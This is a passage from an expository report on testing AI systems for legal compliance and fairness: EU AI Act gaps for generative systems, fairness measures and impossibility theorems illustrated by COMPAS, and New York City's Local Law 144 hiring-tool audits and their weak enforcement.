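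The last step is to state when a test result stops being valid. The company regularly updated the chatbot's document collection but never reassessed the system afterwards. Over six weeks and three updates, the chatbot's rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. If ordinary queries resembled the test questions, made-up answers would have risen from about 380 to about 850 a day. The Act requires a fresh conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets its requirements) only after a "substantial modification". The model had not changed, so the document updates did not clearly count as one.

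Paul and Nandy's check compares a digital fingerprint of the document collection with the one from the last assessment, and it caught the first update. A changed fingerprint does not show that the answers got worse, so the system has to be tested again. Under their scheme, the mildest signals trigger an automatic retest within four hours, more serious ones also require a human review within 48 hours, and a new capability requires a full reassessment. Detecting a change is a technical task, but setting the time limits requires a judgment about how long users should bear a risk that nobody has measured.

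The law may eventually help more here. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers of high-risk systems must still monitor them after sale, and the European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the monitoring plan. An earlier version of the Act would have made the template binding.

### Seven gaps between the Act and generative systems

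Paul and Nandy trace these difficulties to the kind of AI the drafters had in mind. The Act's technical requirements suit a program that predicts one thing, such as whether a borrower will repay. A generative system writes open-ended text, and the paper lists seven places where the requirements don't suit such a system.

| Article | What the Act asks for | Where generative systems cause trouble |
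|---|---|---|
| 10 | Sound management of training and test data | One question can get different answers, and retrieved documents change the input |
| 11 and 53 | Documentation of training data | The product's builder depends on the model developer's summary, while its own documents may change daily |
| 9 | Continuous risk management | New prompts or documents change behavior without clearly triggering reassessment |
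| 14 | Effective human oversight | A system that takes several steps in under two seconds outruns any reviewer |
| 15 | "Appropriate levels" of robustness | The range of possible answers has no bounds, and the Act gives no number |
| 9 | Identification of foreseeable risks | Some abilities appear only in larger models or after wide release |
| 10 | Examination for "possible biases" | Text has no single outcome, such as a loan approval, to compare between groups |

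The list leaves out some of the hardest problems, because Paul and Nandy included only gaps that existing open-source tools could check. Their evidence for the framework is also thin. They compared it with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers, and it reproduced all eight of the audit's findings on the chatbot and all four on the marketing system. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing failures the software had flagged. The comparison shows that the framework's results matched one team's judgment of two systems, but it cannot show whether a court would agree.

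Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the "failures" they report depend on their own reading of the Act. That reading looks stretched in one place, where they class the marketing system as limited-risk yet, in three of its four findings, cite articles that apply to high-risk systems. They also wrote for a deadline of August 2, 2026, which the EU has since postponed.

### Requirements without an adequate test

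The procedure cannot be completed for some requirements because nobody has a usable test for them. For *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) went through the whole EU AI Act, matched its requirements for language models to existing benchmarks, and ran up to 23 of these benchmarks on each of 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

They found that explainability and corrigibility were *not yet testable*. No rigorous tool could explain a language model's output or measure how well anyone had explained it, and models' explanations of their own answers were unreliable. Corrigibility, which they drew from a passage in the Act about how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, had no clear technical definition.

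The Act also requires that the people who use a high-risk system can interpret its output. Here Guldimann and colleagues used a proxy called calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The usual measure sorts n answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

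where nₖ is the number of answers in group k. Suppose that a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A low error helps a user decide when to trust an answer, but it doesn't help them understand how the model arrived at it.

Some of the scores were misleading. All 12 models received full marks for protecting personal data because the available tests could not detect memorized data in any of them. All 12 scored zero for traceability because none came with a built-in watermark, a hidden statistical signal that identifies AI output. Guldimann and colleagues averaged the results because the Act does not rank its requirements. The full marks for privacy therefore raised every model's average, and GPT-4 Turbo's leading score of 0.84 is weak evidence of compliance.

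Several of these obstacles have since changed. The duty to mark AI output now applies, so the zeros for traceability describe the models of 2024. Guldimann and colleagues could not examine training data because developers kept it private. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of it, but a summary is not enough to measure bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also lets more companies use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. This narrow permission had covered only providers of high-risk systems, and it now also covers the companies that use those systems and the makers and users of other AI.

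Human oversight became more testable when researchers looked at whole products. Guldimann and colleagues had found no technical requirement for human oversight that applied to a model on its own, while Paul and Nandy wrote seven checks for oversight. Explainability has progressed least. Paul and Nandy leave explaining variable outputs to future work.

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 tools meant to assess compliance, including COMPL-AI. They concluded that such tools are useful only for early orientation and may foster "a false sense of compliance". The 48 reports they analysed came from eight questionnaires, so criticism based on those reports applies less to COMPL-AI, which runs tests on a model.

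### European standards and the postponed duties

An official standard could settle many of the choices that Paul and Nandy leave to each company. In the EU, standards bodies write such standards, called harmonised standards, at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and, if satisfied, submits a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers.

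The standards are late. A Council of the EU presentation records that the Commission moved its deadline from April 2025 to August 2026, with delivery projected for the second half of 2026. To save time, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip its final vote if the consultation before it went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. First editions may be published with known objections, because comments from the consultation are held for the next version.

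The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it harmonised but does not mention a reference in the Official Journal. The standard deals with how a company organizes and documents its work, so the robustness floor in Paul and Nandy's formula must come from another source. The cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, was a draft under consultation in mid-2026, with publication planned for January 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue.

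Legislators responded by postponing the deadline. They cited the delay in standards as one reason for amending the Act in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in November that the duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Both dates will hold even if the standards are still missing. This supports Critch's claim that feasibility affects what the law can demand, since the lack of agreed technical methods helped delay duties that the EU had already enacted.

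The postponement makes the definition of a change more important. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could argue that new documents do not change a chatbot's design. If regulators accepted that, the error rate could double again without bringing the system under the high-risk rules.

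### Whether anyone can demonstrate compliance

Some critics doubt that better procedures will be enough. Before the Act took effect, Bill Marino, a PhD student in computer science at the University of Cambridge, argued in a blog post that it requires things researchers do not know how to provide. The Act requires that people be able to interpret a system's output correctly, but researchers had not agreed on what interpretability means or how to measure it. It also requires resilience against attack, but no known defense stopped inputs designed to make a model err. A company that builds on a closed model also cannot directly verify what the supplier tells it. Marino urged the standards bodies not to set requirements that leading researchers could not foresee a way to meet.

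He later helped to write one of the main replies, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026), which argues that companies will be able to comply, but only by using algorithms that check and correct a system throughout its life. Modern systems change so often that a manual assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished. In the proposed design, a program called the Inspector identifies which provision a system violates and which component is responsible. A second program, the Mechanic, repairs the component, and the Inspector checks again until the system passes. Marino and Lane reject a single overall score like COMPL-AI's because it would not identify what the Mechanic should repair. They also consider it worse to pass a system that breaks the rules than to fail one that complies.

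This answers the objection about speed. Auditors examined Paul and Nandy's chatbot by hand every quarter, for example, while its documents changed much more often. It does not answer the objection about missing tests, because an Inspector cannot check a property that nobody can measure. Marino and Lane also concede that verifying information from untrusted suppliers is still an open problem. One possible method is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let a supplier prove a claim about a model's accuracy without revealing the model. The practitioners Lai and colleagues consulted saw promise in AI tools that match legal duties to project requirements, but had strong concerns about full automation.

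Paul and Nandy ask companies to record the number they chose and their reasons, so that an assessor can contest both. This is more modest than claiming to have found the right number in the Act. Their approach works for robustness and for differences in how a system advises people, where measurements exist and the dispute is over limits. A company can then show that it meets a stated requirement, and regulators and courts can decide whether that requirement satisfies the law. Marino's original objection still holds for explainability, which has no measure that anyone could attach a number to.

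## Choosing a measure of fairness

Unlike explainability, which lacks an agreed measure, fairness has too many, and a system can satisfy one while violating another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden discussed eleven statistical measures in 2021, several of them closely related. Modern research on how to choose between measures grew out of a dispute about software that American courts use.

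### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Officials in many US states consult the scores when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. The program does not use a defendant's race, but in 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Their article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. They obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, searched public records for new arrests over the following two years, and counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

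Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Its mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favor of white ones.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of bias. The company looked at what share of the people COMPAS had rated as higher risk reoffended. By that measure the groups look similar. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of the Black defendants rated as higher risk reoffended, compared with 59% of the white defendants.

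Both calculations can be right because they measure different things. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to flag them wrongly, while a judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend.

### Five measures

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a person has the property the system is meant to predict, such as being arrested in the future. D = 1 means the system flags or selects the person, and S is the person's score. P₁ and P₂ are probabilities within groups 1 and 2, and a vertical bar means "among people with".

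Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, require the system to select the same share of each group:

P₁(D = 1) = P₂(D = 1)

Demographic parity, which requires a system to select people from each group at the same rate, is close to the legal idea of disparate impact, under which a seemingly neutral policy may be unlawful if it harms one group much more than others. The four-fifths rule in US employment law also compares selection rates. Demographic parity suits hiring and university admissions, where a society may want opportunities to reach every group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) finds it difficult to justify for predicting crime. It also ignores which members of each group are selected, so an employer could satisfy it by hiring the best male applicants and an equal share of female applicants at random.

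Equal error rates require equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates (the share of true cases that the system misses):

P₁(D = 1 | Y = 0) = P₂(D = 1 | Y = 0)

P₁(D = 0 | Y = 1) = P₂(D = 0 | Y = 1)

This measure rests on the moral idea that people who behave alike should face the same risk of a mistake, whatever their group. It suits decisions in which a mistake deprives someone of liberty or medical treatment, provided the records reliably show who had the property.

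Calibration across groups requires a score to mean the same thing in each:

P₁(Y = 1 | S = s) = P₂(Y = 1 | S = s) for every score s

Northpointe relied on predictive parity, which is closely related to calibration but compares everyone above a cutoff instead of people with the same score. It requires each group to have the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right. Hedden considers calibration necessary for fairness because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) add a practical reason in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score of 7 meant a 50% risk in one group and a 70% risk in another, a judge would have an incentive to treat the groups differently. Calibration therefore suits scores that a person reads and weighs against other evidence. But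 calibrated scores can still be careless. A lender could ignore income and give everyone in a neighborhood the same score, and the scores could still be calibrated even though the lender turned down reliable borrowers in poor areas.

Individual fairness compares people instead of group averages. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011):

distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y)

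Here d(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much two people differ in ways that matter to the task, and M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person x. If two job applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links the rule to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, and notes that policymakers would have to define d, which is not simple. The rule suits tasks where experts already agree on what makes two cases alike. It leads to equal selection rates only if the two groups are close together under d, so a biased d would produce biased decisions that pass the test.

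Counterfactual fairness compares a person with the person they would have been if a protected attribute, such as sex, had been different, as the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains. If A is the attribute, a its actual value, a′ another value and X everything else known about the person, the requirement is

P(D = 1 with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(D = 1 with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a)

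This measure expresses the idea that an employer should not reject a woman whom it would have accepted as a man. It requires more than Paul and Nandy's probing of a chatbot, which changed only the user's implied demographics. If sex influenced which subjects an applicant studied, the comparison has to change those too. The tester therefore needs a causal model, and the measure suits cases where people understand the causes well. Some philosophers doubt that the comparison makes sense for race or sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that society steers men toward mathematics. If that steering is part of what being male means, nobody can change an applicant's sex and keep everything else about the person the same.

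### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that predictive parity and equal error rates conflict whenever base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect. Her proof uses an identity that holds in any group:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate. To derive the identity, suppose the system assesses N people. It correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N of them, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people without the property gives the false positive rate.

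Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each. If the base rate in the first group is 50%, the system finds 350 of its 500 true cases. It flags 500 people in all, so it wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people without the property, or 30%. If the base rate in the second group is 20%, the system finds 140 of 200 true cases and wrongly flags 60 of the other 800 people, or 7.5%. Someone without the property is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the system's flags are equally reliable in both groups and it misses the same share of true cases.

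An engineer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 30% to match the first group's. The system would then flag 240 people in the second group wrongly and 140 correctly, so only 37% of its flags there would be right, compared with 70% in the first group.

In the Broward County data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV (63%) and false negative rate (28%) for white defendants as for Black defendants, then by the identity its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

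Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about scores, which needs no cutoff. The theorem has three conditions. First, scores are calibrated within each group, so a score of s means a probability of s of having the property. Second, people who have the property get the same average score in both groups. Third, people who don't have the property also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

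The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If people with the property average x in both groups and everyone else averages y, then

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

When the base rates differ, this equation has to hold for two values of p at once, which requires perfect prediction (x = 1 and y = 0). When the base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score satisfies all three conditions, but such a score doesn't distinguish between people. The theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so a court could not avoid this limit by replacing the software with judges' own estimates of risk.

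Equal selection rates also conflict with the other measures. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) consider three properties of a score: it has the same spread in both groups, it has the same spread among people with the same outcome, and a given score means the same thing in both groups. If base rates differ, no useful score can have any two of these properties unless it is perfect. They also note that by the 1970s researchers had found incompatible definitions of fairness in educational and employment tests.

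### Approximate fairness and finer groups

One reply is to accept small violations of several measures. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a model can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. How large a violation to accept remains a practical question. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Bell and colleagues, which found that allowing small violations can make several measures achievable in practice, especially when a model predicts well.

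Elzayn and Goldin explain why accuracy helps. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population, they show that

error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Error imbalance is the gap between groups in the average scores of people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the gap in outcomes among people with the same score. Both are weighted averages. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. The last term compares a group's share of the people with the property with its share of the people without it.

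Halving the squared error therefore halves the total on the left. On the COMPAS data, standard fairness methods tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another, and they raised the total because they made predictions worse. However, violations in opposite directions cancel out in these sums, so a small total can hide serious unfairness to particular people.

Multicalibration requires calibration in many overlapping groups, such as young women or older Black men. An algorithm searches for a group whose scores run too high or too low, corrects those scores and repeats until no group on the list has a large error. This could catch a score that is right for Black defendants on average but exaggerates the risk for older ones. Multicalibration will not equalize error rates, because the groups still have different base rates. The philosopher Lily Hu argues that only a perfect score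 could be calibrated for every possible group, so somebody still has to decide which groups to include.

### Changing the decision

A court or company can also keep the same score but change how it acts on it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) recounts how Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when a calibrated score can produce yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. The paper adds a model in which people adjust their behavior to the decision rule, and proves that some rule in this model achieves both equal error rates and predictive parity. The proof does not show that defendants would respond as the model assumes.

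A simpler method is to set a different cutoff for each group. Chouldechova thinks giving up predictive parity in this way may sometimes be the best option, because keeping it can mean missing many people who reoffend. To lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants while holding PPV at 59%, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. But with separate cutoffs, two defendants with the same score can be treated differently because of their race, which the law prohibits in many settings.

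The consequences of a flag can change as well. Suppose that a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence. Chouldechova shows that, among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is

added sentence × (FPR₁ − FPR₂)

If a high-risk label added 12 months in jail, then at the COMPAS error rates, Black defendants who do not reoffend would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than their white counterparts. If it added one month, the difference would be about six days. If a high score led to beneficial services instead of jail, a false positive would give someone help they didn't need, and few people would call the same error rates unfair to Black defendants.

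### Where base rates come from

The conflict depends on unequal base rates, so critics ask whether the recorded rates are accurate. COMPAS aims to predict reoffending, but the data show arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents will have a higher recorded base rate even if they commit no more crime than people elsewhere. Some scholars recommend using only arrests for violent crime, which they believe policing distorts less. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important error in how the journalists built their two-year Broward County datasets.

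Better data would improve the estimates, but the conflict would disappear only if the true base rates turned out to be equal. Adjusting the data to make the base rates look equal does not change the true rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study of hiring by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled the data to equalize base rates. The result looked fair on the usual measures, but they still found a disparity of about 10% when they checked it against data from audit studies.

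Even accurate base rates may reflect injustice. Black Americans have less wealth on average than white Americans, partly because of past discrimination, and a lender's software may score them lower as a result. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that a lender who acts on such a score compounds the earlier wrong. She counts this as a reason against using the score, though other reasons can outweigh it.

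In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) goes further and blames the impossibility on the habit of studying one decision in isolation. His alternative draws on theories of substantive equality, which look at the social conditions around a decision. For bail, this could mean asking whether courts should jail people based on a prediction at all, particularly one as weak as COMPAS's. Only 61% of the defendants it rated as higher risk had a new arrest within two years. Green's argument is persuasive about what reformers should study, but judges still have to decide bail cases in the meantime, and their decisions will produce some pattern of errors.

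### What mathematics can settle

Designers can use mathematics to determine whether a system satisfies a given measure of fairness, which measures can hold together, and how much of one they must give up to gain more of another. But passing a checklist of tests does not prove that a system is fair. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass every test on any finite list and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. Their theorem does not establish whether the failed test matters morally, and the test might concern a difference that nobody would think unfair.

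Deciding which differences matter is a political choice. In the bail case, someone has to weigh jailing a defendant needlessly against releasing one who then commits a crime, decide which groups to compare, and set how large a gap is tolerable. The chapter *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls fairness an essentially contested concept, because people who agree on it in the abstract can still disagree about how to put it into practice. If a law requires only that software be "unbiased", the company that sells it can pick a measure its product already passes. A legislature or regulator could instead name the measure for each use and explain why it matters most there.

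A designer can usually satisfy any one of equal selection rates, equal error rates or calibration, with some loss of accuracy or worse results on the other measures. The impossibility results therefore do not justify companies in dismissing the demand for fairness as infeasible. Under Critch's rule against exaggeration, researchers can tell lawmakers that each of these requirements is achievable, as long as they also say which others it rules out.

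## Testing AI systems for unfair treatment

After lawmakers choose a measure of fairness, someone must collect the data and calculate it. In American hiring, the usual measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants that a tool puts forward. In a thorough audit, auditors obtain data on applicants' groups, compute each group's selection rate, and apply a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They also test whether chance could explain the gap between groups, look for a less discriminatory alternative, and test again after any change.

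### A bias audit of a hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses software to choose which applicants to interview. An auditor needs to know each applicant's group and whether the software selected them. Group data are often the hardest to get, because many applicants decline to state their race or sex. Suppose the records here are complete and show that the software selected 30% of the men and 20% of the women.

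The four-fifths rule compares each group with the group that did best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67, so the tool fails this test, but that doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EEOC itself has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

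The ratio also takes no account of how many people applied. A standard test for chance divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r × (1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' selection rates, r is the overall rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. With 50 applicants in each group, the tool selected 15 men and 10 women, and z is about 1.15. A tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least that large about 25% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, z is about 5.2, and such a tool would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a million audits. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.33 to 1.34 in the small audit and from 0.57 to 0.78 in the large one.

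A tool can also pass the four-fifths rule and fail the test for chance. If it selected 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.9, above the rule's threshold of 0.8, but a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. Neither calculation can determine whether a gap of five percentage points is too large.

The search for an alternative comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) describes how a case proceeds. The plaintiff first identifies a practice that disadvantages one group more than others. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

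An employer can do this search before anyone sues. Suppose the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common among the women. The developer removes that feature, and the new version selects 265 of the 1,000 men and 235 of the 1,000 women, keeping the total at 500 interviews. The ratio rises to 0.89, and a neutral tool would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time. If the people selected do the job as well as those the old version selected, the employer would struggle to justify going back.

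The new version still needs a test on fresh applicants, because a developer who tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the best ratio has partly selected for luck. Gerchick and colleagues cite the related worry of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or models that make the results look better.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City made part of this procedure compulsory in July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median.

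The law does not require anyone to test whether a difference arose by chance or to look for alternatives, and it sets no minimum ratio. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance says that employers need not act on the results. The employer in the example could therefore publish its ratio of 0.67, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, though it might violate other discrimination laws.

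Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The city kept no public register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. A smaller study, *Null Compliance* (2024), collected 386 ratios from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report, and found that 96% of them exceeded 0.8. The two findings are compatible because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. If each ratio in the smaller study independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 70% of the reports would contain at least one low ratio.

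Some of the published figures had little to do with how employers used the tools. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants, and in one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. Reporting the share of each group that scores above the median can also hide disparities. Two groups may be equally likely to score above the median while one is almost absent from the top 5%, and an employer may interview only the top 5%.

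Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and the group of x further applicants is unknown, then

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

If 20 of a group's 100 known applicants were selected, and another 50 applicants' group is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 13% to 47%. If the best-performing group's rate is 30%, the impact ratio lies between 0.44 and 1.56, so the audit cannot show whether the tool passes. Gerchick and colleagues applied these limits to the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumes the worst case, in which all the unknown applicants belong to one group.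 If they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure would fall to 28%.

### Missing audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody outside the other 373 companies can tell whether they broke the law by not publishing an audit, because the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software.

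Employers make that judgment themselves, and the law offers no formal way to challenge it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls their discretion "unfettered". A company with no published audit might not use such a tool, might think its tool falls outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Because of it, researchers can count the employers who comply but not those who don't, and the published results may come disproportionately from employers with little to hide.

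Employers also have a reason not to publish their ratios. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, with a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.67 could help a plaintiff bring a much more expensive lawsuit.

The city had more power than the students to find out, but rarely used it. The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found it "ineffective". When his staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

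Those 32 companies had all published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The exercise could therefore reveal poor audits but not missing ones. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts bias audits for employers, add that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It declined to investigate why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. The department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it had hardly looked for any.

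The department has since changed leadership. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive commissioner and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The new staff could supply the technical skill the earlier reviews lacked, but better enforcement alone would not narrow employers' discretion over coverage.

### Discrimination law in the United States and Europe

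American law distinguishes intentional discrimination, called disparate treatment, from disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. An employer that sets its software to reject women commits disparate treatment. Selection-rate audits were designed mainly to detect disparate impact, and the federal government is withdrawing from enforcing the rules against it.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced its opinion that the EEOC's 1978 disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they had pressured employers to discriminate by race. On October 16, the EEOC sent the White House's regulatory office a final rule to rescind the interpretive parts of those guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The agency planned for the change to take effect in January 2027, according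 to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

None of this repeals Title VII, so applicants and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. Employers may even lose some protection. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the old guidelines gave employers a safe harbor if they properly validated their selection methods, and that rescinding the guidelines removes it but leaves the liability. A large gap that an employer can't explain may also serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC still pursues.

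Several states have moved the other way. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups. New York added disparate impact to its human rights law in December 2025. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that Connecticut's new law allows evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. That rule gives companies a reason to run tests that no statute requires.

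Vendors may also become liable. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, most of whom lease their tools from vendors that control the software and its training data. In the lawsuit against Workday, a federal judge ruled in July 2024 that the plaintiff could pursue the company as an agent of the employers who used its software. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* adds that in May 2025 the court conditionally certified a collective action for age discrimination. If the agency theory succeeds, vendors, who are best able to test and repair the tools, would have a strong legal reason to do so.

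The European Union still prohibits indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact. Under its equality directives, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directives set no fixed ratio like the four-fifths rule. The AI Act's duty to examine data for bias has been postponed until December 2027 for hiring software. European applicants are therefore legally protected from biased outcomes, but for now they may have little access to the test results that would reveal them.

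### Protected attributes in a test

An auditor needs to know each applicant's race and sex, but the people and software making the decision generally must not use them, so employers usually keep this data in a separate file. Removing such attributes from a tool's inputs is not enough, because other details can stand in for them. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) lists graduation year, zip code and continuous employment as examples. A developer without group data will struggle to tell which details are acting as substitutes.

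Changes in federal policy could make those data scarcer. The EEOC has proposed dropping its requirement to keep records that allow analysis by race and sex, and plans to end an annual workforce report. Together, these steps could remove the main federal mandate to collect applicants' demographic data. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion can also complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing. EU data protection law gives special protection to racial and ethnic data, with only a narrow exception for finding and correcting bias.

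Auditors sometimes guess people's groups from their names or addresses instead. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which tends to shrink the measured gap. In the original example, suppose there are equal numbers of men and women and the auditor guesses the wrong sex for one in four people. The measured selection rates become 27.5% and 22.5%. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82, so a tool that should fail the four-fifths rule passes it.

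### Repairing a biased tool

Developers can repair a tool by changing its training data, its training or its cut-offs. One way to change the data is to give some records more weight:

weight = (group's share × outcome's share) / share of records with both

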